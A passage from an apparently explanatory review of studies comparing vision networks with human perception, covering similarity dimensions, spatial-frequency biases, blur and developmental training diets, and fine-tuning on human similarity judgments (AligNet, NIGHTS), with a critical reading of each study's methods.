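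The overall correlation between human and network similarities was 0.55, and the best-matched pairs of dimensions reached 0.80. But even well-matched pairs covered different things. Animals had consistently high weights on one human dimension. On the closest network dimension, some animals had very low weights, while cages and mesh had high ones, perhaps because they often appear in photographs of animals. The network's dimensions had looked coherent and human-like when examined with standard tools for explaining networks, such as heat maps of the important image regions, and the differences became clear only in the direct comparison.

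Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time to see which ones each choice depended on. In a sizable share of cases, people and the network picked the same odd one out for different reasons. This is a real case similar to the example of the two networks that agreed about dogs while one relied on the collar.

The study doesn't show that VGG-16 would classify different things as animals than people would. VGG-16 was trained to name objects, not to judge their similarity, and people comparing objects at their own pace can use knowledge they may not need for quick recognition. Mahner and colleagues leave open whether human object recognition has a similar visual bias. CLIP also had a visual bias, though a weaker one than VGG-16's.

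*Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions from networks with varied designs and found that some recur regardless of architecture or training task. These recurring dimensions include semantic properties as well as simple image statistics. A network can therefore share some dimensions with many others and still have the idiosyncrasies that metamers reveal.

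### Which kind of agreement goes with features people can interpret

If a network organizes images as people do, people should find it easier to understand what its internal features respond to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this with six vision transformers and 377 participants. They used sparse autoencoders to break each network's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps of the regions responsible. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image or described the feature in words.

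The clicking task gives a localizability score, where 50 is chance and 100 is the maximum. A transformer trained on category labels scored 86. The four foundation models, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, scored between 71 and 80, so newer and more broadly trained models were not easier to understand. The researchers then checked which properties of the six models were associated with high scores.

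| Property of the model | Correlation with localizability | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Features respond to small, confined regions | 0.91 | 0.011 |
| Agrees with people on coarse similarity (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.036 |
| Agrees with people on coarse similarity (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.110 |
| Agrees with people on fine similarity (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.705 |
| Agrees with people on fine similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | 0.418 |
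| Uses the image regions that people attend to | 0.14 | 0.798 |

Coarse similarity concerns broad distinctions, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Agreement between networks and people on these distinctions was associated with features that people could interpret, but agreement on which parts of an image to use was not. A network can use the same part of an image as a person and still encode something different. For example, it might use a dog's face but respond to the texture of the fur around the eyes. A heat map that matches human attention is therefore evidence about which region a network relies on, but only weak evidence about what concept it has learned.

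These correlations are tentative, since they come from only six models. Colin and colleagues report 15 correlations between human agreement and interpretability, counting the two measures based on descriptions. Only the three involving THINGS were significant, and these largely repeat one another because the interpretability measures are closely related. The models also differ in training data and objective, so the study can't show that better coarse agreement would make features easier to interpret.

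Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they understood a feature. They were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest localizability score, yet their descriptions of its features varied more than for any other model. Before calling something a network's "dog feature", a researcher should therefore check whether people can predict its response to new images, including unusual-looking dogs and other things that look like dogs.

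## Training networks toward human frequency preferences

Measuring how a trained network uses spatial frequencies doesn't show what changing that use would do. Suppose that, within a group of networks, those that rely most on the human frequency band are also the hardest to fool with adversarial perturbations. The reliance may cause the robustness, or something else about those networks may cause both. To find out, researchers have to change the reliance, keep the rest of the training the same, and measure robustness again.

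Researchers usually train networks toward human frequency preferences by blurring or filtering some of the training images, or by scrambling certain frequencies in them. They then need to check that the training changed how much the network relies on different frequencies. Otherwise, an unchanged robustness score could mean either that frequency reliance doesn't affect robustness or that the training failed to change that reliance.

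### Networks guided by brain activity

Shao and colleagues did both steps. They began with seven networks that earlier work had trained to classify photographs and imitate human brain activity at the same time. Training pushed activity in a late layer of each network toward brain scanner recordings from one region of the ventral visual stream, the chain of areas that people use to recognize objects. Each network was guided by a different region, from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to TO, a much later one. Networks guided by later regions generally resisted adversarial attacks better. Four control networks, trained with no guidance, random targets, or brain activity matched to the wrong images, were less robust.

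One explanation for this was that brain guidance teaches a network to rely on low frequencies. Another was that it teaches the network to rely on the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image, where noise most disrupts human recognition. Earlier experiments could not distinguish between these explanations because the blur they used to favor low frequencies also left part of that band intact.

### Reading reliance from adversarial perturbations

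An attacker who can change each pixel only slightly does best to put the change where the network is most sensitive. The frequencies in a successful perturbation therefore indicate which frequencies the network relies on. Shao and colleagues attacked each network with a limit of 4/255 per pixel and kept only the perturbations that turned a correct answer into a wrong one, about 1,900 per network. They split each perturbation τ into waves and computed the power of each wave, averaged over the three color channels:

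P(u, v) = ⅓ · Σ |F(τ_c)(u, v)|²

F is the Fourier transform, c is the color channel, and u and v are the horizontal and vertical frequencies, so the wave has √(u² + v²) cycles per image. A band's reliance score is its share of the perturbation's total power. For example, if 15% of the power is between 28 and 56 cycles per image, that band scores 0.15.

The method may be flawed because an attack that shifts most pixels up or down by the maximum allowed produces hard-edged patterns, which contain high frequencies regardless of which frequencies the network relies on. But Shao and colleagues found nearly the same profiles when they limited the perturbation's total size instead of the change per pixel. They also compared every network with the unguided one, which removes much of the attack's own effect.

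Perturbations for all the networks had little power at the lowest frequencies and more at high ones. Brain guidance shifted this pattern slightly. Shao and colleagues then correlated the shift in each frequency band with the gain in robustness across ten networks, and found notable correlations in four of the six bands.

| Band, cycles per image | Rank correlation with gain in robustness |
|---|---|
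| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 (human band) | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

With ten networks, a rank correlation of 0.98 means that the two orderings differed by only about two swaps between neighbors. The four findings are not independent, because the shares add up to 100% and a larger share in one band leaves less for the others. A rank correlation also ignores magnitude, so tiny differences in reliance could produce the same 0.98 as large ones.

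The ten networks differ mainly in which brain activity, if any, guided them. Any property that changes steadily from V1 to TO would correlate with robustness in this group, whether or not it affected robustness.

### Scrambling everything outside a band

Shao and colleagues used phase scrambling to impose a frequency preference directly. Each wave in an image has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its light and dark stripes). Edges appear where many waves line up. Shifting the waves by random amounts preserves the image's power at every frequency but turns it into a cloudy pattern with no recognizable objects.

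They scrambled only the waves outside a chosen band. A mask M gives each frequency a weight between 0 and 1, and the new phase is the angle of

M · e^(iφ) + (1 − M) · e^(iφ_r)

where φ is the original phase and φ_r is a random one. The original phase survives where M is 1, and the random phase replaces it where M is 0. Where M is 0.5, the result lies halfway between the two.

They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 50 ImageNet categories, replacing 30% of the training images with scrambled versions for a weak bias or 50% for a strong one. All the test images were unscrambled. There were four kinds of mask:

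- The human-band mask was a bell curve with the width and center that Subramanian and colleagues had measured in people.
- The extreme low-frequency mask kept only frequencies below about 3.5 cycles per image.
- The fixed-blur mask kept what a Gaussian blur of 1.5 pixels would keep.
- The mixed-blur mask varied from image to image, following blurs of different strengths.

The last two overlap with the human band. For a 224-pixel image, the fixed-blur mask has a weight of 0.50 at 28 cycles, 0.25 at 39.6 and 0.06 at 56. If robustness came from the human band, the human-band mask should have helped most, these two somewhat, and the extreme low-frequency mask least.

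The paper gives the center of the human-band mask as 4.5 on a scale of log₂ cycles per image, which would be 22.6 cycles, outside the band. The intended center is presumably 39.6 cycles, because in the original measurement 4.5 was the number of octaves above 1.75 cycles. It is worth checking the published code before reusing the mask.

### Imposing the human band made networks less robust

Robustness here is the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength, with per-pixel limits from 1/255 to 7/255. Networks trained toward the human band scored clearly lower than ordinary ones, and the stronger bias lowered scores further. The low-frequency masks left robustness unchanged or raised it slightly. The perturbation spectra confirmed that training had increased the networks' reliance on the intended bands.

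Brain guidance had increased reliance on both the human band and low frequencies, so Shao and colleagues tested whether the human band helps only in combination with low frequencies. They used the human-band mask on some scrambled images and the extreme low-frequency mask on others. Reliance on both bands rose, but robustness again fell below that of ordinary networks. They also did the reverse, scrambling one band and leaving the rest intact. Scrambling the human band reduced robustness, but scrambling the lowest frequencies reduced it more.

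The near-perfect correlation therefore did not predict the effect of training networks to rely on the human band. This is strong evidence that relying on the band is not enough to make a network robust. However, the area score also depends on ordinary accuracy, because a network that recognizes fewer untouched pictures will usually recognize fewer attacked ones too. Some of the drop in the score may come from training on images with most of their structure destroyed.

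The experiment also doesn't quite settle whether a narrower recognition channel would help, as Subramanian and colleagues suggested. A network's perturbations could show more reliance on the human band without the network getting better at ignoring noise outside it, which is the ability that masking measures. Shao and colleagues describe the earlier work as linking robustness to concentration on the human band, but among the adversarially trained networks in that work, robustness was associated with wider channels.

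### How much low frequencies help

Shao and colleagues argue that low-frequency reliance can't explain the benefit of brain guidance either, because low-frequency training shifted reliance a lot but improved robustness only modestly. For a fairer comparison, they trained another set of low-frequency networks with a recipe close to that of the brain-guided ones, which had started from pretrained weights. The extreme low-frequency mask shifted reliance about twice as much as brain guidance did, and the mixed-blur mask shifted it up to four times as much. The network trained with the extreme mask was no more robust than any of the brain-guided ones, while the one trained with the mixed-blur mask was as robust as the network guided by LO, a region late in the visual stream.

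Matching the LO-guided network is a meaningful gain. If robustness follows the order in which the paper lists the regions, only the TO-guided network did better, so low-frequency training can apparently produce much of the robustness that brain guidance does. But the size of the shift toward low frequencies does not determine the gain, since the LO-guided network was just as robust with hardly any shift.

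The result also depends on how the bias is imposed. When Shao and colleagues filtered out the unwanted frequencies instead of scrambling them, reliance shifted less precisely and robustness did not improve under any mask. Filtering removes those frequencies from some images, but the network can still use them in the rest. Scrambling keeps them but makes them misleading, so training discourages the network from using them. *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the same project, reports no gain in robustness from either band, using filtering and a noise-based method. The modest benefit of low frequencies is therefore less certain than the harm from the human band.

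### Where a network looks and what it extracts

Shao and colleagues also asked whether frequency training makes a network organize images as the brain does. They took 1,000 photographs that one person had viewed in a scanner and computed the distance between the brain responses to each pair, separately for V1, V4 and TO. They did the same for each network's second-to-last layer. Two photographs that evoke similar brain responses should also be close together in a brain-like network.

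Most frequency-trained networks were no more brain-like than ordinary ones. The strong mixed-blur bias modestly improved the match with V1 and V4, but by far less than brain-guided training did. All the networks, including the ordinary one, scored higher for TO, and frequency training gave no clear advantage there. The brain-guided networks are a demanding reference because their training rewarded a match with these regions. But frequency training brought little gain even over ordinary networks, whose training had no such reward.

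They interpret this to mean that frequency training teaches a network which frequencies to use but not which features to extract from them. A network that uses the human band to recognize dogs could be relying on the outline of the muzzle or the texture of the fur, and either would put perturbation power in that band. Brain activity contains information about which features matter to people, so training on it can favor one feature over the other.

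On this view, the shift toward human frequencies is a by-product of learning more human-like features. Shao and colleagues suggest that robustness comes instead from how the brain arranges its representations, with images of the same kind of object close together and easy to separate from others. Earlier work found that brain-guided networks group categories more compactly, and that copying only the coarse arrangement of human representations reproduced the pattern of robustness gains. The frequency experiment fits this explanation but doesn't test it, because it didn't change the arrangement while holding frequency reliance fixed.

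Another possibility is that altering the training images is the wrong method. In the brain, frequency preferences vary from cell to cell and depend partly on how the cells are wired. An earlier study did improve robustness by placing a fixed low-pass filter in front of a network. But the filter also changes the gradients an attacker uses, so it may have weakened the attack without making the network's features more robust.

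### Adding blur throughout training

Other researchers have changed the training images for other reasons, mainly to make networks rely more on shape and tolerate poor image quality. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (Jang and Tong, 2024) starts from the fact that much of what people see is blurry, because vision is sharp only near the center of gaze and objects nearer or farther than the one in focus are blurred. Photographs in training collections, however, are mostly sharp.

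Jang and Tong trained eight convolutional networks in three ways. The first version was trained only on sharp images. In the weak-blur version, 69% of the images were sharp and most of the rest only slightly blurred, an estimate of how often objects appear out of focus in daily life. In the strong-blur version, blurs of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels were equally common. They then showed the networks gratings of different frequencies to find which frequency each unit preferred. Blur training lowered the preferred frequencies, shifting the networks toward coarser detail, and strong blur lowered them most. Blur training also broadened the range of frequencies to which many units responded, especially in middle layers.

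Networks trained with strong blur chose shape over texture more than 60% of the time, well below the human rate. Blur training improved accuracy on 14 of 19 kinds of image damage, including several kinds of noise that were absent from training. Strong blur did not help with fog, snow, frost or reduced contrast. Error consistency with people increased on the model-vs-human benchmark, this time because of a change in the network's weights rather than a filter on the test images.

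Jang and Tong report a better match with the brain, which seems to conflict with the results of Shao and colleagues, but the two studies partly agree. Both found the clearest gains in early visual areas, and Shao and colleagues got theirs with a mixed-blur mask taken from Jang and Tong's method. Jang and Tong also found some gains in later human areas, but not in recordings from the corresponding monkey areas, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex. They compared each brain area with the network layer that matched it best, while Shao and colleagues used only the second-to-last layer, where improvements in early processing may no longer be visible.

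### A developmental visual diet

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated how human vision matures. They combined measurements of people from birth to age 25 into three curves, for acuity, contrast sensitivity and color vision, and used these curves to degrade the training images. The images were blurry, low in detail and nearly gray early in training, and became normal as the simulated age increased.

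For acuity, they applied a Gaussian blur that shrank with age. A newborn's acuity of 20/600 corresponds to a blur of about 9 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. For color, they mixed each image with a gray copy. For contrast, they split the image into waves and deleted every wave with a power below a threshold:

T = P_max · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest wave, t is the age in months, C is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are settings. With C at 0 and β at 0.0001, the threshold deletes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power, and when C reaches 1, it deletes nothing.

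Lu and colleagues tried a range of settings on a small dataset and chose three, which they used unchanged to train ResNet-50 on ecoset (1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories). All tests used sharp, full-color images. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The setting chosen for accuracy raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced setting raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. The setting chosen for shape bias reached 0.90, which is within the human range, but had the lowest accuracy of the three.

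The pattern also held for ImageNet, for eight other architectures with the balanced setting, and for networks that learned without labels. Changing the training images can therefore close much of the gap in shape bias between people and networks, without a larger network or more data. Many of these comparisons use a single training run, but differences as large as 0.34 to 0.90 are unlikely to be due to chance.

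### Why contrast mattered more than blur

Lu and colleagues trained separate networks with different parts of the diet. Contrast development alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, against 0.85 for the full balanced diet in this comparison. Acuity alone gave 0.41, and acuity and color together gave 0.44. They conclude that the increase in shape bias comes mainly from contrast, not from the blur that earlier studies had emphasized.

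Spatial frequency may still have mattered, because photographs have little power at high frequencies and a power threshold therefore deletes mostly fine detail. The contrast stage is in effect another low-pass filter, but one that adapts to each picture. It can keep a strong fine wave, such as one from a crisp outline, and delete a weak coarse one. Lu and colleagues argue that strong coarse waves carry the overall structure of an object, while weak ones carry mostly uniform texture.

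The comparison with blur is also uneven. Acuity matures faster than contrast sensitivity, so the blur faded earlier in training than the contrast reduction did. Jang and Tong kept strong blur in training until the end, and their networks reached a shape bias above 0.6. The two studies used different networks and datasets, but the difference suggests that the 0.41 result may reflect how briefly the blur lasted as much as the effect of blur itself. A fair test would give blur and contrast reduction the same schedule and remove the same amount of image power with each.

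### Hidden shapes, damaged images and small attacks

A network can have a high shape bias and still make poor use of overall shape, as the visual anagrams showed. Lu and colleagues therefore used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 scenes whose elements together form a hidden object. For instance, the buildings of a medieval village might form the outline of a cat.

| Network | Names the hidden shape |
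|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylized images | 14.3% |
| ResNet-50, diet chosen for accuracy | 16.4% |
| ResNet-50, diet chosen for shape | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |

The most informative comparison is with the network trained on stylized images, which also has a high shape bias but named the hidden shape less than half as often as the network trained on the strongest diet. The diet therefore seems to have improved the use of overall shape, not just the score on conflicting cues.

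The comparison with GPT-4o and Gemini is weaker. According to the main text, these models were told to look for the shape, but the prompt in the methods only requests the best ImageNet label. A model that answered "castle" for the village may have detected the cat but ranked "castle" as the better label. These are also older models, so the result provides little evidence about current ones.

The balanced diet roughly doubled accuracy on images with high levels of noise, blur or bad weather, and tripled or quadrupled it on images with problems such as compression and missing pixels. Contrast development again contributed most. Acuity development alone did little to improve accuracy on noisy images, though Jang and Tong's lasting blur had helped. This again suggests that the duration of blur matters.

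Accuracy under the strongest version of a standard iterative adversarial attack also rose, from 11% without the diet to 39% with it. But the perturbations were limited to 0.001 of the brightness range, about a quarter of one step on the 255-step scale. If such an image were saved as an ordinary 8-bit file, rounding could erase the whole perturbation. The weakest attack that Shao and colleagues used was almost four times as strong. Even if the diet let a network withstand perturbations three times as large, its accuracy would fall to 11% at 0.003, which is still weaker than any attack they used. Jang and Tong also used a limit of 0.001 and found a rise from 13.6% to 19.6%.

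Lu and colleagues also tested what they call black-box attacks, which added random noise without searching for a change that would fool the network. The diet outperformed adversarial training on some of these tests, especially those with random black and white pixels. Adversarially trained networks did better against attacks that use the network's gradients. The diet therefore helps a network tolerate damaged images and takes less than a quarter of the computing time of adversarial training, but it has not been shown to replace adversarial training against a determined attacker.

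### Whether the order matters

If early visual limitations help because they come first, the same degraded images should help less in random order. Lu and colleagues tested this by shuffling the simulated ages, so that a network might get newborn vision in one round of training and adult vision in the next. From a simulated age of about 20 months onward, shape bias averaged across the three runs stayed higher with the natural order than with the shuffled order.

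Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, using networks that learned from unlabeled videos. (A different Cai and colleagues measured contrast sensitivity in foundation models.) The networks learned to represent neighboring video frames similarly. Their training went from blurry to sharp and from gray to color, with no contrast stage. The paper reports errors on damaged images relative to those of AlexNet, so lower scores are better. Networks trained on the color schedule scored 84.8% when it ran in its natural order, 87.3% when it was shuffled and 94.1% when it was reversed.

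The reversed order is not a fair control, because training then ends with nearly gray images and the test uses color. Shuffling is fairer, but in some cases it evidently disrupted training altogether. In one test with 50 categories, a vision transformer reached 80.2% accuracy with the natural order, 80.4% with standard training and 16.8% with the shuffled order. The gap between the natural and shuffled orders therefore doesn't measure a benefit of starting with poor vision.

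Their full method begins with the diet and then switches to standard training. After training on video from one infant's head-mounted camera, all four kinds of network made fewer errors on damaged images from the same camera than they did with standard training. Shape bias improved much less, by 0.1 to 9.3 percentage points. The shape bias scores come from only three categories and use a different formula, so they are not comparable with the 0.90 of Lu and colleagues. One of the four networks scored 41.1% on silhouettes, compared with 54.4% after standard training. Standard training did not link neighboring frames, so some of the gains may come from linking frames rather than from degrading the images.

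Studies of blur alone give less support to the natural order. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found that a steady mixture of blurred and sharp images worked best, that going from blurred to sharp was "not very beneficial", and that blur training did little or nothing to improve recognition of overall shape. Jang and Tong kept blurred images in the training set because they had seen networks lose the ability to recognize blurry objects once the training images became sharp.

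These results are compatible. A network that must recognize blurry images at the end of training needs continued training on them. Shape bias on sharp images is a separate outcome, and an early preference for shape might persist even if tolerance of blur does not. In Lu and colleagues' diet, the slower contrast stage also kept degrading the images after most of the blur had gone. Shuffling each stage separately would show whether the order of the blur matters.

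### Why the two lines of work can both be right

Shao and colleagues found that imposing human-like frequency reliance helped networks little, while Lu and colleagues found large benefits from imitating human vision. But Shao and colleagues favored a fixed frequency band in a fixed share of the images throughout training, whereas Lu and colleagues changed all the images gradually. The most effective part of Lu and colleagues' method selected waves by strength, regardless of frequency. Neither acuity nor contrast development specifically favors the band from 28 to 56 cycles.

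They also measured different outcomes. Shao and colleagues tested attacks of up to 7/255 and similarity to brain activity, but not shape bias or hidden shapes. Lu and colleagues tested shape and damaged images, but their attacks were too weak for comparison, and they did not measure whether reliance on any frequency band had changed. A network can learn to recognize a cat with elephant skin by its shape and still be easy to fool with a perturbation of 4/255.

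Both groups have published their code, so the missing measurements can be made. Perturbation spectra for the diet-trained networks would show whether, along with their shape bias, they rely more on lower frequencies. Attacks at 1/255 and above would show whether they are robust to more than very small perturbations. Testing the phase-scrambled networks on hidden shapes would show whether favoring low frequencies is enough to make networks use overall shape better. If it is not, the benefit of the diet probably depends on which waves remain within each band, or on when the network receives them.

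## Testing whether human-aligned models generalize as intended

A developmental diet changes the images a network learns from. Researchers can also train a network on people's answers, usually judgments about which images are alike. They hope the network will learn the features behind those answers and use them on new images. Many such networks do better on standard benchmarks, but scores can also improve for reasons that don't involve those features.

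### A test in which the shortcut fails

Suppose the animal shelter's network has learned to identify dogs by their collars. The shelter wants to know whether fine-tuning (further training of an already trained network) on human similarity judgments would make it go by the animal instead. A sound test has four steps:

1. Choose human judgments that can separate the two features. Given a dog with a collar, a dog without one and a cat with one, people will mostly pick the cat as the odd one out, while a network that goes by collars will pick the bare dog. Judgments about an airplane, an elephant and a football would not separate the two.
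2. Fine-tune several copies of the network on the same images but with different answers. One copy gets the human choices, and another gets the same choices shuffled among the triplets. A third gets choices from a consistent non-human rule, such as which two images are closest pixel by pixel.
3. Test all the copies and the original network on new pictures of dogs and cats with and without collars. Score the pictures where collar and animal disagree separately from the rest.
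4. Repeat the test with a shortcut that the human judgments did not cover, such as a kennel in the background.

The copy trained on shuffled choices shows what extra training on these images does without any human information. But shuffled choices follow no pattern, so training on them may damage the network, and the human-tuned copy could then look good only because it was damaged less. The copy trained on the non-human rule controls for this, because its choices do follow a pattern. The fourth step tests how far the training generalizes. If a network stops relying on collars but still relies on kennels, it has learned something about collars without learning that the animal is what matters.

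### Why higher accuracy on shifted data is not enough

Researchers often test a fine-tuned network on shifted data, meaning images that differ in source or kind from the training images. Accuracy on such images can rise even as the network relies more on a shortcut.

Suppose collars still give the right answer for 90% of the shelter's new pictures. Before fine-tuning, the network classifies 80% of those pictures correctly and 20% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 74%. After fine-tuning, the figures are 90% and 10%, for an overall accuracy of 82%. Overall accuracy has risen by 8 percentage points, even though accuracy on pictures with misleading collars has halved.

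Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to human judgments, such as additional images or labels from a stronger network. It can fall when a network starts using the intended feature, if the shortcut was the better predictor in that test set. Separately scoring the pictures where the shortcut and the intended feature conflict reveals reliance on the shortcut, and comparison with the control copies shows how much of a gain came from the human judgments.

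### How AligNet passes human judgments to other models

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues described AligNet, a method for training networks on similarity judgments, in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025). They argue that networks represent close relatives, such as dog breeds, fairly well but organize broad categories poorly. One classifier, for example, placed lizards close to plants and fruits with similar textures, colors or backgrounds.

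Human data could correct this, but there is too little to train a large network directly. THINGS has millions of odd-one-out choices but only one image per object. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used the human choices to adjust one strong network, the teacher, and then used it to label many more images to train other networks, the students.

1. **Fit the teacher.** They froze SigLIP-So400m, a network trained on images and text, and learned a linear transformation of its representations, x′ = Wx + b, that predicts human choices. The targets were estimated probabilities that people would choose each image, so the teacher also learned where people are unsure. A penalty kept W close to a simple rescaling, to preserve what the network knew about close relatives. The teacher's accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Chance is 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits accuracy to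 about 66.7%.
2. **Build new triplets.** They grouped the 1.28 million ImageNet training images into clusters according to the teacher's transformed representations. They then drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another.
3. **Label the triplets.** The teacher computes a similarity S for each of the three pairs and converts these into probabilities that a pair belongs together:

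P(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

Similarities of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

4. **Train the students.** Each student adjusts its weights to bring its own three probabilities, q, closer to the teacher's, p. The training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p · log(p/q), which is zero when the two sets match. Another penalty keeps the weights close to their starting values.

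The students therefore learn about people only through the teacher's transformation, not directly from human answers. This makes it easy to build a control that leaves out the first step and keeps the rest, which Muttenthaler and colleagues call UnaligNet.

### What AligNet improved and what it did not

The table shows how often seven students chose the same odd one out as people. Each range runs from the lowest-scoring student to the highest.

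| Test | Agreement between people | Original students | UnaligNet | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 66.7% | 34.8–51.2% | 46.4–50.0% | 59.4–62.5% |
| Levels, distant categories | 61.9% | 35.5–57.4% | 49.4–58.8% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Levels, within a category | 65.9% | 40.8–62.9% | 55.3–59.8% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Levels, two of one class | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | 88.5–93.2% | 93.1–94.2% |

The human transformation mattered here, especially for distant categories. AligNet students also became less certain on triplets that people took longer to judge. For distant categories, the correlation between a student's uncertainty and human response time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

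Some student models scored above the level of agreement between people. As with error consistency, a model that follows the majority can do this because it lacks each person's quirks.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested the students on ordinary machine learning tasks.

| Test | Change after AligNet tuning |
|---|---|
| Learning from one labeled example per class, ten datasets | Better in 32 of 40 comparisons |
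| BREEDS: new subtypes, such as poodles after training on Dalmatians | Better for every model on all four datasets |
| ImageNet-A: photographs that networks tend to misclassify | 5.6 points better on average, at most 9.5 |
| ImageNet-C: photographs with noise, blur and other damage | 1.8 points better on average, but SigLIP models slightly worse |
| ImageNet-R: drawings, sculptures and other renditions | 1.4 points better on average, but SigLIP models slightly worse |
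| BAPPS: small patches with distortions | Very small changes, mostly gains, with DINOv1 worse on one part |

For SigLIP2, a newer and stronger network, the effect on the ImageNet variants was negligible or harmful, though the network still improved in most of the other tests. The benefit may therefore shrink as networks improve. Among ordinary classifiers, however, the benefit grew with network size. With ten labeled examples per class, accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points for the smallest of three vision transformers and by 8.3 points for the largest.

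One baseline in the supplement is misleading. The supplement lists an ordinary vision transformer at 34.3 on ImageNet-C and the AligNet version at 72.3, but the first number comes from another group's survey, so the 38-point difference is not a reliable measure of the gain. Muttenthaler and colleagues' own before-and-after comparison, which shows an average gain of 1.8 points, is the one to use.

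### How much of the gain comes from people

The human judgments contributed little to learning from one example. The UnaligNet students, which learned from the same strong teacher without the human transformation, achieved most of the improvement. AligNet was better in 80 of 110 further comparisons, usually by a small amount. The advantage is consistent, but the comparisons reuse the same networks and datasets, so they provide less evidence than 110 independent tests would.

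Muttenthaler and colleagues note that some students outperformed their teacher on one of the BREEDS datasets, and take this as a hint that the human judgments mattered more there. But a student can also outperform its teacher because of its own earlier training. Comparing AligNet and UnaligNet students on BREEDS would test their interpretation more directly.

None of the accuracy tests shows whether the students stopped relying on a shortcut. BREEDS changes the subtypes of animals and objects, but it does not pair a dog with a cue that usually indicates a cat. ImageNet-A contains photographs that mislead networks, but it does not record which cue is misleading in each. After AligNet tuning, the representations of lizards moved away from those of plants and toward those of other animals, which suggests that the students rely less on background and texture. Researchers could test this by photographing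 lizards and leaves on each other's usual backgrounds.

The closest test to a conflict test used similarity judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues asked people about cases in which an AligNet student and an unaligned one disagreed, and every participant agreed more often with the AligNet student. This is good evidence that the human organization of categories carried over to images that nobody had judged during training. But the test only measured what the network treats as similar, and a classifier built on top of the network could still rely on a cue such as a collar.

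### Fine-tuning on images that are nearly the same

AligNet starts from judgments about different kinds of objects. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) instead used NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgments about which of two generated variations is closer to a reference image. They kept only triplets on which six to ten people had all agreed.

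Their training pushes the variation that people chose closer to the reference than the one they rejected:

loss = max(0, 0.05 − (d_rejected − d_chosen))

Here d is the cosine distance between the network's representations of the reference and the variation. If the chosen image is at a distance of 0.25 and the rejected one at 0.27, the loss is 0.03. Once the rejected image is at least 0.05 farther away than the chosen one, the triplet no longer affects training. The researchers tuned a small set of added weights on 13,900 triplets and compared each network with its original version. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the tuned version did better.

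| Task | Tuned version better | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 | DINOv2's average error on one dataset fell from 57.5 to 44.9 |
| Finding the same item of clothing | 18 of 18 | A combination of three networks rose from 13.5% to 23.4% |
| Outlining objects | 16 of 20 | DINO improved on all 10 measures, DINOv2 on 6 |
| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 | DINO improved on 17 of 18 measures, DINOv2 on 10 |
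| Classifying natural images | 7 of 42 | OpenCLIP's accuracy on pet breeds fell from 90.4% to 83.7% |

The gains in outlining and depth therefore depend heavily on DINO, the older network. Some of the test datasets were in DINOv2's original training data, and Sundaram and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on other images made the network less suited to them. OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model, also classified new images more accurately when tuned networks picked its three labeled example images.

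The read-out also matters for accuracy, as a counting test shows. On Clevr-Count, a set of pictures of simple rendered objects, tuning reduced the error of all six networks when the count was taken from the nearest images, but five of the six did worse than before when a linear classifier was trained to give the exact number. Sundaram and colleagues argue that a classifier is a poor test here because it treats a near miss like any other error. The results also fit the idea that tuning made the distances between images depend more on the number of objects, without adding information that a classifier could use.

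Classification accuracy fell for all six tuned networks, both on a collection of textures and on pet breeds. The researchers suggest that people call two images similar when they look alike, even if they belong to different categories. But on a test of locating a small shape, every tuned network gained at least 12 percentage points.

### What the other triplets ruled out

Sundaram and colleagues repeated the training with the same number of triplets from BAPPS, THINGS or ImageNet. Each ImageNet triplet had two images from one class and a third from another. On counting and clothing, training on BAPPS or ImageNet changed the results little, training on THINGS made them worse, and only training on NIGHTS improved them substantially. Therefore, neither extra training alone nor human data in general explains the gains.

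The images in NIGHTS could still explain some of the improvements. Many of its triplets contain different numbers of objects, so the network trains on differences in number that the other datasets may lack. Sundaram and colleagues partly tested whether exposure to generated images explains the improvements by including SynCLR, which had already been trained on such images and still improved. The missing comparison is training on NIGHTS with shuffled or non-human choices, which would change only the answers.

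The amount of tuning also mattered. Performance on the clothing task rose quickly, then declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed above the original level. The decline was larger when Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned students directly on THINGS. In almost all settings, accuracy after one labeled example per ImageNet class fell below that of the original network. AligNet's students also matched the human choices on THINGS better than students trained directly on those choices, which suggests overfitting on the small set of images. The harm from THINGS in one study is therefore compatible with the benefit in the other, because AligNet first spread the judgments over many more images.

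### Why moderate alignment might be the worst

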